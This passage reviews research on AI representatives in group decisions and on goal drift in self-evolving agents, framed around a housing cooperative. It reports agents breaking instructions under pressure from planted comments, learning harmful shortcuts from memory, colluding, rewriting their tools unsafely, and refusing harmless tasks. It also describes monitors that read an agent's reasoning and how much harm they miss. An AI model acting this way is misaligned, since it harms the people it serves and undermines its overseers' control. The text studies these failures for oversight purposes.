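Critics have mostly disputed the machine's purpose. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the website of Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of debate. A real discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but they may still end up disagreeing.

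Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that a language model and its designers chose the questions, that participants worked alone, and that the process could not end in an acknowledged disagreement. The most important objection for unstated preferences is that the machine treats people's preferences as already formed, when deliberation is partly meant to form them. Participants did change their minds, which partly answers this objection, but they did so after reading statements selected for their popularity, and nobody had to answer another participant's objection.

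Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) respond to some of these concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a discussion paper that reports no new experiment. They note that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. It is also a weak point, because the reward model may predict rankings badly for people who write in non-standard English, and a wrong prediction in effect casts the wrong vote for that person. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors. This would be a form of revision, in which a principal corrects what an agent believes about them.

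The experiments stopped at groups of five, and optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce bland statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* therefore proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two further stages. Members could inspect the statement at every stage, but merging in stages can distort the result. With 25 people at five tables, for example, a view can win a majority of tables with only nine supporters, three at each of three tables. The machine tends to produce compromises, which might reduce this distortion, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

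Participants would still have to read and write a lot. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform that gives this work to AI representatives, agents that each speak or vote for a particular person in a group decision.

### Replacing one person in the group

An AI representative needs a standard of success. The obvious one is that it should say what the person would have said, but this is too strict about wording and too lenient about small errors that build up over a discussion. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that the group's outcome should be worth just as much to the people concerned when the agent takes part in their place. Formally, they compare

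E[Q(outcome with the real people)] and E[Q(outcome with the agents)]

where Q gives each person's payoff from an outcome. The smaller the largest gap between the two, across all the decision procedures and payoff functions under consideration, the better the agents represent the people.

The researchers tested the idea on records of 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a person's critique from the question, the person's opinion and the draft statement. In groups that the models had not seen in training, they then replaced either one critique or all of them with model-written ones. Payoffs were clearly worse with critiques from untrained models, but fell little or not at all with critiques from the trained models.

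In one example, the real participant supported a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The larger trained model made the same point, but the smaller one just agreed with the draft, which would have removed the objection from the discussion. Agents that agree too easily could be a wider problem, since *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the pattern in its title.

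The experiment's main weakness is that another model estimated the payoffs, so nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new outcome. The agents also wrote only the critiques and relied on opinions that people had written.

Comparing outcomes can also hide an agent's mistakes when one person has little influence. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced a single critique with one from an untrained model, the estimated payoffs still fell. But another language model rated the new group statements about equally close to the originals whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. Similarly, if the cooperative approves a boiler by 60 votes to 40, an agent that casts one member's vote the wrong way doesn't change the outcome. The formal definition avoids this problem by covering many procedures, including ones where that vote would be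 decisive, but the experiment used only one. A cooperative should therefore also check whether each agent voted as its member would have.

### Digital twins of named people

A digital twin is a language model that receives information about one real person and is asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies in which 1,784 Americans and their twins answered the same questions, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

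Accuracy here means one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
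| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person did almost as well as the one that reached an accuracy of 0.748. Suppose 80 of the cooperative's 100 members dislike drilling on Saturdays. An agent that answers "no drilling" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about the other 20 members, who most need individual representation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the typical person's answers.

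Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, tested on 183 questions that had not been used to build them. The best accuracy was 78.8%, only slightly above that of Peng and colleagues, but the best correlation was 0.59, about three times as high. Answers to the survey's other questions may have helped predict the missing ones, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on entirely new studies. A cooperative's decisions could resemble either case. A twin built from a member's past votes on repairs may predict the next repair vote well but still fail on the first question about a heat pump.

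Twins built from raw records of past answers were more accurate than twins built from written summaries of the person, and adding more information had diminishing returns. Interviews may also help. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe earlier work in which Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The resulting twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for a model given only demographics, but only 0.66 in economic games. Peng and colleagues caution that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

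Those last scores are "normalised": Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. In another set of twins, a raw accuracy of 72% became a normalised score of 0.88, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. The adjustment is reasonable when people have firm views and sometimes answer carelessly, but it can mislead when they have no views.

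### A class that trained its own agents

A twin usually works from existing records, but a person can also teach an agent deliberately. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, a 2026 account by a Stanford instructor with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a class of thirty undergraduates who tried this. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that the votes would serve as a test. In class, each student then explained their views to an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent voted on the same proposals.

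On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. Two students' agents matched all ten. One of these students answered about twenty questions, noticed that they were repetitive, and asked for ten that the agent expected her to find hard. The other answered only a few questions but told the agent to challenge his replies. The account tentatively recommends both approaches.

Two perfect scores are weak support for that advice. The account gives odds of about 1 in 4,600 that two would occur if the agents were flipping coins. For thirty agents the odds are nearer 1 in 2,450, but coin-flipping is the wrong comparison because the agents were right 62% of the time. An agent with that accuracy gets all ten votes right with probability 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%, so the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty such agents is about 2.6%.

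This is still unlikely enough to suggest that some agents were better than others, but some students may have been easier to predict. If ten students' agents were right 80% of the time and the other twenty were right 53% of the time, the average would still be 62%, and two or more perfect scores would occur about 30% of the time. The class would have to assign interviewing styles at random and repeat the test with new proposals before crediting the style. It would also need a simpler predictor for comparison, since an agent that always voted with the class majority might have reached 62% too.

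#### The simulated legislature

A week later, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on three of the most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make speeches or buy and sell votes. Students could watch but not intervene, and the software enforced any deal an agent accepted.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other two. The student said this was what he would have wanted, though it could have been luck. Another agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student. Many agents paid for votes they already had.

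The instructor concluded that agents need to know how strongly their principals care and what they would refuse to trade. Almost none of these agents knew this. One run with worthless tokens and no comparison group cannot establish how common such failures are, but the failures fit the theory of distortion. For example, an agent that knows a member wants a lift, but not that she cannot manage the stairs, may trade her vote for a small favour.

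The cooperative could ask each member to divide 100 points among the issues. A member has less reason to exaggerate to an agent that bargains only for her than to one that adds up everyone's points, but she may still not bother to explain her preferences. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that people tell their agents more when their preferences conflict, because people who agree can rely on what the others disclose.

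### Following wishes or judging interests

The students wanted agents that would vote as they did, which is the delegate's role. *From Delegates to Trustees* compares it with the trustee's. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then asked four language models to vote for them on 20 policies. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit the voter, either in the short and long term or in each of six five-year periods. For the six periods, the score was

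U = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … + γ⁵u₅

where u is the benefit in each period and a γ closer to 1 gives the future more weight.

Whoever sets the discount factor γ makes much of the agent's decision in advance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cheap roof repair is worth 50 to a member in the first period and 40 in each later one, while an expensive repair is worth 30 and then 60. The agent votes for the expensive repair once γ exceeds about 0.51. If the member is eighty, a higher γ also gives more weight to years she may not live to see.

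The table gives the percentage of invented voters for whom each model voted yes, first as a delegate and then as a trustee.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 63 → 96 | 65 → 100 | 65 → 100 | 65 → 100 |
| More immigration | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Higher minimum wage | 36 → 28 | 67 → 98 | 65 → 95 | 68 → 99 |
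| Higher tariffs | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |

Experts disagree on fifteen of the policies, including the first three in the table. On these, trustees that emphasised the long term generally moved towards the position the model took when it wasn't answering for a particular voter. On the five policies with an expert consensus, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees generally moved towards the experts' position.

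The researchers conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but bring more bias to contested ones. However, the models' default positions agreed with the experts on all five settled questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees followed the evidence or their defaults. The tariff results also complicate the conclusion, because economists broadly favour free trade, yet both Claude models, acting as trustees, voted for higher tariffs on behalf of nearly everyone.

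No real people took part, so the study did not measure whether the delegates were accurate or whether people would have approved of the trustees' decisions afterwards. It still gives the cooperative a reason to limit an agent's trustee role to questions such as whether the boiler is safe, where someone can check its judgement against a surveyor's. If agents acted as trustees on the colour of the stairwell, the votes cast for all 100 members could reflect the model's taste instead of their own.

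### Voting for people who stay away

Many of the cooperative's members will not vote, and an agent could vote for them. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this by giving language models profiles of real voters and comparing the models' ballots with the voters' own. The data covered American presidential elections and a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose which local projects to fund.

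The models matched individual choices 84.5% of the time in the American elections, which they treated as a choice between two options. In Aarau, where there were many projects and the ballots were more complex, agreement fell to 28% for a trial vote in a survey and to under 6% for the real vote. These percentages measure agreement on how voters ranked pairs of options. Setting a cooperative's maintenance budget seems much closer to the Aarau vote than to a presidential election.

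The winning projects matched better than the individual ballots did, especially under proportional voting rules. The usual "greedy" rule funds projects in order of votes, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports. Under equal shares and a related rule called Phragmén's, the match with the human outcome averaged 69.9%, well above the match under the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which explains part of the gap, but it still did better when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

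A hypothetical vote shows why. The cooperative has £100,000. A full roof repair costs all of it and has 51 supporters. The other 49 members support a £40,000 playground, and 45 of the roof's supporters also support £40,000 of new lighting. The greedy rule picks the roof. If AI stand-ins wrongly move two votes from the roof to the playground, it picks the playground and the lighting instead. Under equal shares, each member has £1,000 to spend on projects they support. With or without the error, that is enough to fund the playground and the lighting but not the roof.

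Equal shares is therefore less sensitive to the stand-ins' mistakes in this case, but it leaves the roof unrepaired and £20,000 unspent. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reject an expensive, popular project in favour of several cheaper ones. A cooperative would need to pay for essential repairs first, then apply equal shares to the rest of the budget.

The study also found that stand-ins did more to restore the original result when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced voters at random. But these likely abstainers had actually voted, and the researchers identified them from survey answers about digital skills, political engagement and trust in institutions. People who really abstain may differ, and they are unlikely to have filled in a survey about which kinds of project they favour, the information that helped the models most.

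*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies a series of votes meant to represent everyone fairly over time. Absences made the results markedly less fair under various voting methods, but agents that had learned the absent voters' preferences reliably reduced the unfairness. This only works if the absent voters have preferences to learn, and some members stay away because they have no opinion.

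### When there is no answer to match

Most studies of individuals score an agent by comparing its answer with the person's own. This is a fair test for the night-shift nurse, who already knows what she wants, but not for members who have never thought about heat pumps. An agent that reproduces their answers may only have predicted how they would react to a form.

Normalised scores can make an agent look accurate when people have no preferences to predict. Suppose the members have no view on heat pumps and answer yes or no at random. If they are asked again two weeks later, about half will repeat their answer by chance. An agent that flips a coin will also match about half the answers, and dividing its 50% accuracy by the members' 50% consistency gives it a perfect score of 1.0. Researchers should report how consistent people were on each question, because low consistency may mean there was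 little to predict.

The Stanford students had the same difficulty. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that they were unsure what they thought on many issues, and that it sometimes felt as if Claude was doing the thinking for them. One student's agent suggested that his answers reflected a wish for transparency without restrictions. He had never put it that way but agreed at once. It is unclear whether he already held this principle or got it from the agent. If the principle explains votes he cast before hearing it, he probably already held it. This test would not work on a subject he had never considered, because there would be no earlier votes to check.

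A better experiment would ask the agent to predict what members will think once they have looked into the question. The cooperative's agent could write down how each member would vote on the heat pump after reading the surveyor's report and discussing it for an evening. Someone else would keep the predictions sealed until the members had done both and voted, so that the predictions could not influence anyone. Even this experiment would not cover the hidden cellar, where the agent must act before the members can look into the question.

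## Experiments on agents whose behaviour shifts as they learn

A test with sealed predictions would show how well the agent knows the members on one evening. A cooperative that keeps its agent for three years also needs to know whether the agent will still behave the same way in the third year, since both the agent and the members' values may change in that time. Several experiments have measured this kind of drift in agents.

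A language model's parameters, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed after release. An agent built on the model can still behave differently over time, because the model's output depends on its input text, and the agent keeps adding to that text.

An agent's behaviour can shift most immediately through its context, which is everything the model reads before each step, including its instructions, its messages and the record of what it has done so far. After a month of quotes and complaints, the cooperative's mandate is a few lines at the top of a very long record. When the record gets too long, the software may replace it with a summary, which can omit the rules. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that summaries tend to preserve the hard norms that safety tests check but lose softer rules specific to one deployment, such as a requirement to get three quotes. A simple defence is to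 store the rules separately so that they are not summarised. This protects only written rules, and most of what "look after the building" means was never written down.

An agent's behaviour can also change in ways that last beyond a single session. The agent may store memories of past jobs and look them up when a similar job arrives, or write notes for later sessions, which would otherwise start with no record. It may write small programs to reuse as tools, or rearrange the steps it follows to do a job. Some agents train further on their own experience, which changes their parameters.

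### Pressure from messages and from the agent's own record

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) evaluated goal drift by having four language models manage a fictional fund's portfolio. Some stocks were profitable and others had low emissions, so an agent could not serve both goals. The instructions gave the agent one goal. It then received news articles and stakeholder emails favouring the other, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

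When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Emails worked better when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded a change. Firmer instructions, which told the agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other, removed most of the drift. A cooperative can't easily use such instructions, because its members want a sound roof, low charges and a quiet building, and the agent has to weigh all three.

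Firm instructions also failed when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, the agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell some of the old ones. The models generally drifted more through inaction than through action. The cooperative's equivalent would be an agent that returns to planned maintenance after a winter of emergency repairs but keeps paying the emergency contractors' retainers.

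Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. The first was the length of the record, but padding the context with one repeated token (a word or part of a word) caused much less drift. The second was that the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that this explanation is right, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The third was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the goal as they work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and Claude drifted more when it took over GPT-4o mini's. But most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained, so the researchers considered this explanation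 secondary.

#### Newer models in the same test

These four models are now old, and most newer ones pass the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps under pressure.

The researchers then gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, and had the model take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. If a cooperative upgrades the model behind its agent and gives the new model the old log, the new model could therefore continue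 the old agent's drift.

In another test, the researchers had the agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to require lower emissions, much as a general meeting might adopt a new mandate. They left the record of its earlier work in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old one. When a group's values have changed, amending the mandate may therefore not be enough, and the members should check that the agent has adopted the new one.

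Results also varied with the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered from a drifted record. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each stock-trading test with only ten random seeds and each hospital test with five.

#### Drift towards the model's own values

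Models drift more easily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One setting instructed agents to send out raw user records under an authorised agreement. Some runs included code comments, supposedly from colleagues and auditors, in favour of making the records anonymous. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction almost every time with these comments and never without them. When the instruction required anonymity and the comments opposed it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke the instruction.

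The results for security were similar. GPT-5 mini was told to save time by skipping a login check, while comments urged caution. By the ninth task, it was ignoring the instruction in all ten runs. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, mostly drifted less, but its clearest drift was away from privacy, so the direction of drift depends on the model.

Some members might welcome an agent that leans towards privacy and security, but anyone who can leave it a message can exploit that tendency. A contractor who describes his quote as an urgent safety matter might persuade the agent to drop the three-quote rule. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, in small code bases with somewhat artificial rules, so their results do not show whether agents drift in the same way over matters such as cost or appearance.

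### What agents learn from their own successes

Agents can drift without pressure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repair. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code and carried out 0.6%. With its own lessons in the context, it refused 54.4%, carried out 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

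A second experiment by the same team followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. The cooperative's agent might change in a similar way if a member warmly praised a single invoice that was generous to them.

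The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a shortcut that harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcuts tempting, so the percentage does not measure how often agents would acquire such memories on their own.

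Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect their own memories, but only from harmless web and household tasks. They then tested whether the agents would carry out harmful requests. All seven models became less safe. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

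GPT-4o's figure on the web tasks rose from 37% to 51% when agents learned as they went, but only to 38% when equally long, uninformative instructions replaced the memories, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the rise. The memories mostly recorded how to complete a task and hardly ever when not to attempt one. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless by itself.

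#### A sensible habit in the wrong place

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, show how a habit that works on easy problems can hurt performance on hard ones. Their agents solved mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected reward on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 points on a hard problem.

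The agents practised on easy problems, where skipping the tool usually made sense, and the researchers then tested them on hard ones. DPO and GRPO in the table are training methods the researchers used beforehand to encourage tool use. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO from rewards for the model's own attempts. The figures show the change over five rounds.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Correct answers to hard problems |
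|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The extra training helped at first, but its advantage was gone by the fifth round. In the cooperative, an agent might handle a hundred dripping taps without a surveyor, learn that it doesn't need one, and then fail to call one for a bulging wall.

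Habits can also spread between agents. In another of Han and colleagues' tests, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them took part. With a threshold of four, training against collusion cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. The rate climbed again over three rounds when the threshold was low, as early successes encouraged the other agents. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged them and it nearly stopped. The effects of training lasted better in a bargaining game, where agents trained with DPO mostly kept to their assigned side for all six rounds.

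### Working conditions and notes to later sessions

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026), the experiment that has attracted the most attention, concerns agents' political opinions. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. Half had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half had adequate work rejected for five or six rounds without being told what was wrong. The researchers separately varied the manager's tone, how the team's pay was divided and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. Afterwards the agents answered a survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

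Repetitive, arbitrary work made all three models more critical of the system's legitimacy. Their responses shifted most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions. Pay, tone and threats had no large effect.

The shifts were roughly 2% to 5% of the scale, or about 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Dividing each shift by the usual spread of answers gives a standardised effect, and the largest was 0.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers often call an effect of that size medium to large, but a shift this small in points can produce it only if answers hardly vary from session to session. The 0.6 therefore reflects how easy the effect is to detect more than how far opinions moved.

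An agent normally starts a new session without any shift from earlier ones, but notes can pass a shift on. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the work. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the lighter work. Those whose predecessors had done the repetitive work still gave more radical answers on average.

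The request for a note probably encouraged this, because the agent was asked for the most important things it had noticed or realised, for use in a different setting. A cooperative's agent would more likely leave practical notes, such as which plumber answers the phone. Those might carry over less of the mood of the job, but the experiment did not compare the two kinds of note.

#### Role-play or a change of values

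Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of which describes resentful workers. A model given a story about an overworked Worker C will probably continue it with the opinions such a character would hold. Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that "roleplaying" is in a sense an accurate description, and they saw signs in some of the writing that the models knew they were in a study. The effect of the notes does not settle whether the models were only roleplaying, because a note also gives the next model a sort of character to play.

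Role-play seems the better explanation, since the models' parameters never changed and a session without a note starts afresh. Role-play could still matter to the people an agent serves if an agent playing a resentful worker judges an insurance claim differently or takes less care over a job. So far there is evidence that tedious work changes what agents say about society, but not that it changes how they would spend a maintenance budget. The experiment measured opinions, tweets and opinion articles, and the researchers left shirking and sabotage to later work.

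### Tools, workflows and rules that agents write themselves

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write their own tools. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a program for a harmless job, then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, because either the program was insecure or the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to find names and phone numbers in customer data, then used it on medical records, where it missed the ages and postcodes that can identify a patient. The study had no comparison group of agents that wrote no tools, so the results are clearer evidence of careless work than of change over time.

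The workflow experiment compared an agent's behaviour before and after optimisation. A program spent 20 rounds improving the steps by which the agent wrote code, judging them only by how well the code worked. The winning workflow made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured the most detailed attempt. More detailed answers to harmful requests also do more damage.

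Further training on an agent's own experience changed its behaviour gradually. In one method, a model writes its own coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues found that such models became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites.

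Agents may also write rules for one another. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an earlier project in which agents with conflicting goals divided a limited pool of tokens and, with the researcher's encouragement, designed their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. By then the agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedure and worried that they had created loopholes they could no longer track. This is one anecdote without a comparison group, but it suggests that a cooperative that lets its agent propose changes to the mandate should limit the mandate's length and require a vote on every addition.

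### Ordinary feedback, with no attacker

Agents that learn from attackers or from badly designed rewards may well go wrong. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary feedback is enough to cause this. The agents were personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files covering email, health, money and travel. Each agent worked through a series of everyday tasks, was told whether it had completed them, and could rewrite one part of itself (its standing instructions, its memory or its tools). The researchers then switched learning off and gave new tasks to both the agent and a copy that had never learned. All of these tasks could be completed safely.

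Learning made the agents more useful but less safe. They completed 47.2% of the new tasks and failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies completed 35.7% of the tasks and failed no safety tests. One agent rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Other agents turned a shortcut that had pleased the user once into a general rule. Rewriting tools was the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory.

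The contrast between 316 failures and none is largely a result of the method, a search procedure that revised each task up to five times to find versions where the learning agent failed and its copy did not. The 316 failures show that everyday feedback can cause lasting harm and that a search designed to find such cases often succeeds, but not how often the harm would occur in normal use.

A fairer comparison counts every version of every task that the search tried. Learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the copies failed 833, or 24%. Even this gap probably overstates the effect, since the search targeted differences in that direction. The copies' failures also show that an agent can be unsafe even if it never learns.

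### How far the countermeasures restored behaviour

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of these problems. They told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, and they added a safety reminder to the final step of the workflow. The last column shows how much of the decline each remedy reversed.

| Problem and measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy | Recovered |
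|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons in memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Shortcuts in memory: harmful choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Improved workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

All three recovered only about a quarter. Extra safety training raised the rate of safe answers from a model that had trained itself only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. A plain instruction worked much better when agents were deciding whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. When asked to check the software's safety first, Qwen3-235B rejected 69% of the samples, up from 7%.

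Zhao and colleagues found that agents became safer when their memories included past refusals of harmful tasks, but the agents then began to refuse harmless tasks too. The cooperative's agent might, for example, refuse to book an electrician because the job involves live wires.

Another option is to read an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. Das and colleagues built a monitor that did this for agents running on one model, Kimi K2.5. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from rewritten instructions or memories but only 55% of the harm from rewritten tools. Someone therefore has to inspect the tools as well, because an agent can run a faulty program even when its reasoning looks harmless.

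Deleting bad memories is probably the surest remedy. In Shao and colleagues' tests of shortcuts, the same models made no harmful choices without memories. But the cooperative would also lose what the agent had learned about the building, so it would do better to keep dated copies of the memories and restore the last good one. If the agent trains itself, the cooperative would also need to keep old versions of the model.

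### Older models and staged tasks

Newer models have reduced some kinds of drift more than others. Within a year, they had almost stopped giving way to the messages in Arike and colleagues' original test, but stored experience remains a problem. In Zhao and colleagues' web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much safer than GPT-4o at first, but memories raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 35% for both. *SEABench* tested more recent models, and the best of them, GPT 5.6 Luna, still failed 30% of the safety tests that the search had found. None of these experiments covers the strongest models available in December 2026, so the exact percentages are out of date. The causes of drift are less likely to have changed, because current agents still learn by storing text and rereading it.

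The staged tasks differ from a cooperative's work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The pressure in the stock-trading simulation was more explicit and persistent than most agents would face, which probably exaggerates drift. The goals were also unusually clear, with one right answer at each step. An agent with a vague mandate could drift a long way before anyone was sure it had. Many of the studies measured whether agents would carry out harmful requests, which is only a rough guide to whether they would neglect a problem such as damp. None of the agents managed a real budget for a group.

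Most of the experiments were also short. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes sequences of up to 1,847 interactions and a 42% fall in the rate of successful tasks, but these figures come from a simulation of how agents might behave, not from running agents. Zhao and colleagues tested real models, and their longest test ran for slightly more than 800 steps, with safety still declining at the end. A building manager's agent that handled ten jobs a day would reach that point in under three months.

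## Theory and experiments on supervising an agent that knows more than its supervisors

To notice a slow decline like that, the cooperative's members have to supervise an agent that has read every survey, quote and invoice, though most of them have read none. They can oversee it in six ways, each of which requires them to know something different.

| Means of oversight | What the members need to know | Main weakness |
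|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Whether a plan is good, before its deadline | Slow, and adds little if members cannot judge the plan |
| Sampled audits | What the agent did and what it should have done | Usually miss rare failures |
| Complaints by those affected | That something has harmed them and that the agent caused it | Miss harm that nobody notices |
| Limits on budget and permissions | How large a loss they can bear and which actions are permanent | Block some good decisions too |
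| Reversal | That an action was wrong, while they can still undo it | Fails once the concrete has set |
| Dismissal | That the agent is worse than its likely replacement | Comes after the damage |

Setting limits on an agent requires the least knowledge from members. Members who know nothing about plumbing can still decide that no job above £2,000 goes ahead without a vote, and the limit holds even if the agent is as overconfident as one can be in the off-switch game. Approving plans in advance requires the most knowledge, because members must judge a plan before seeing its results. Reversing a decision or dismissing the agent is useful only after somebody has found a problem, so both depend on audits and complaints.

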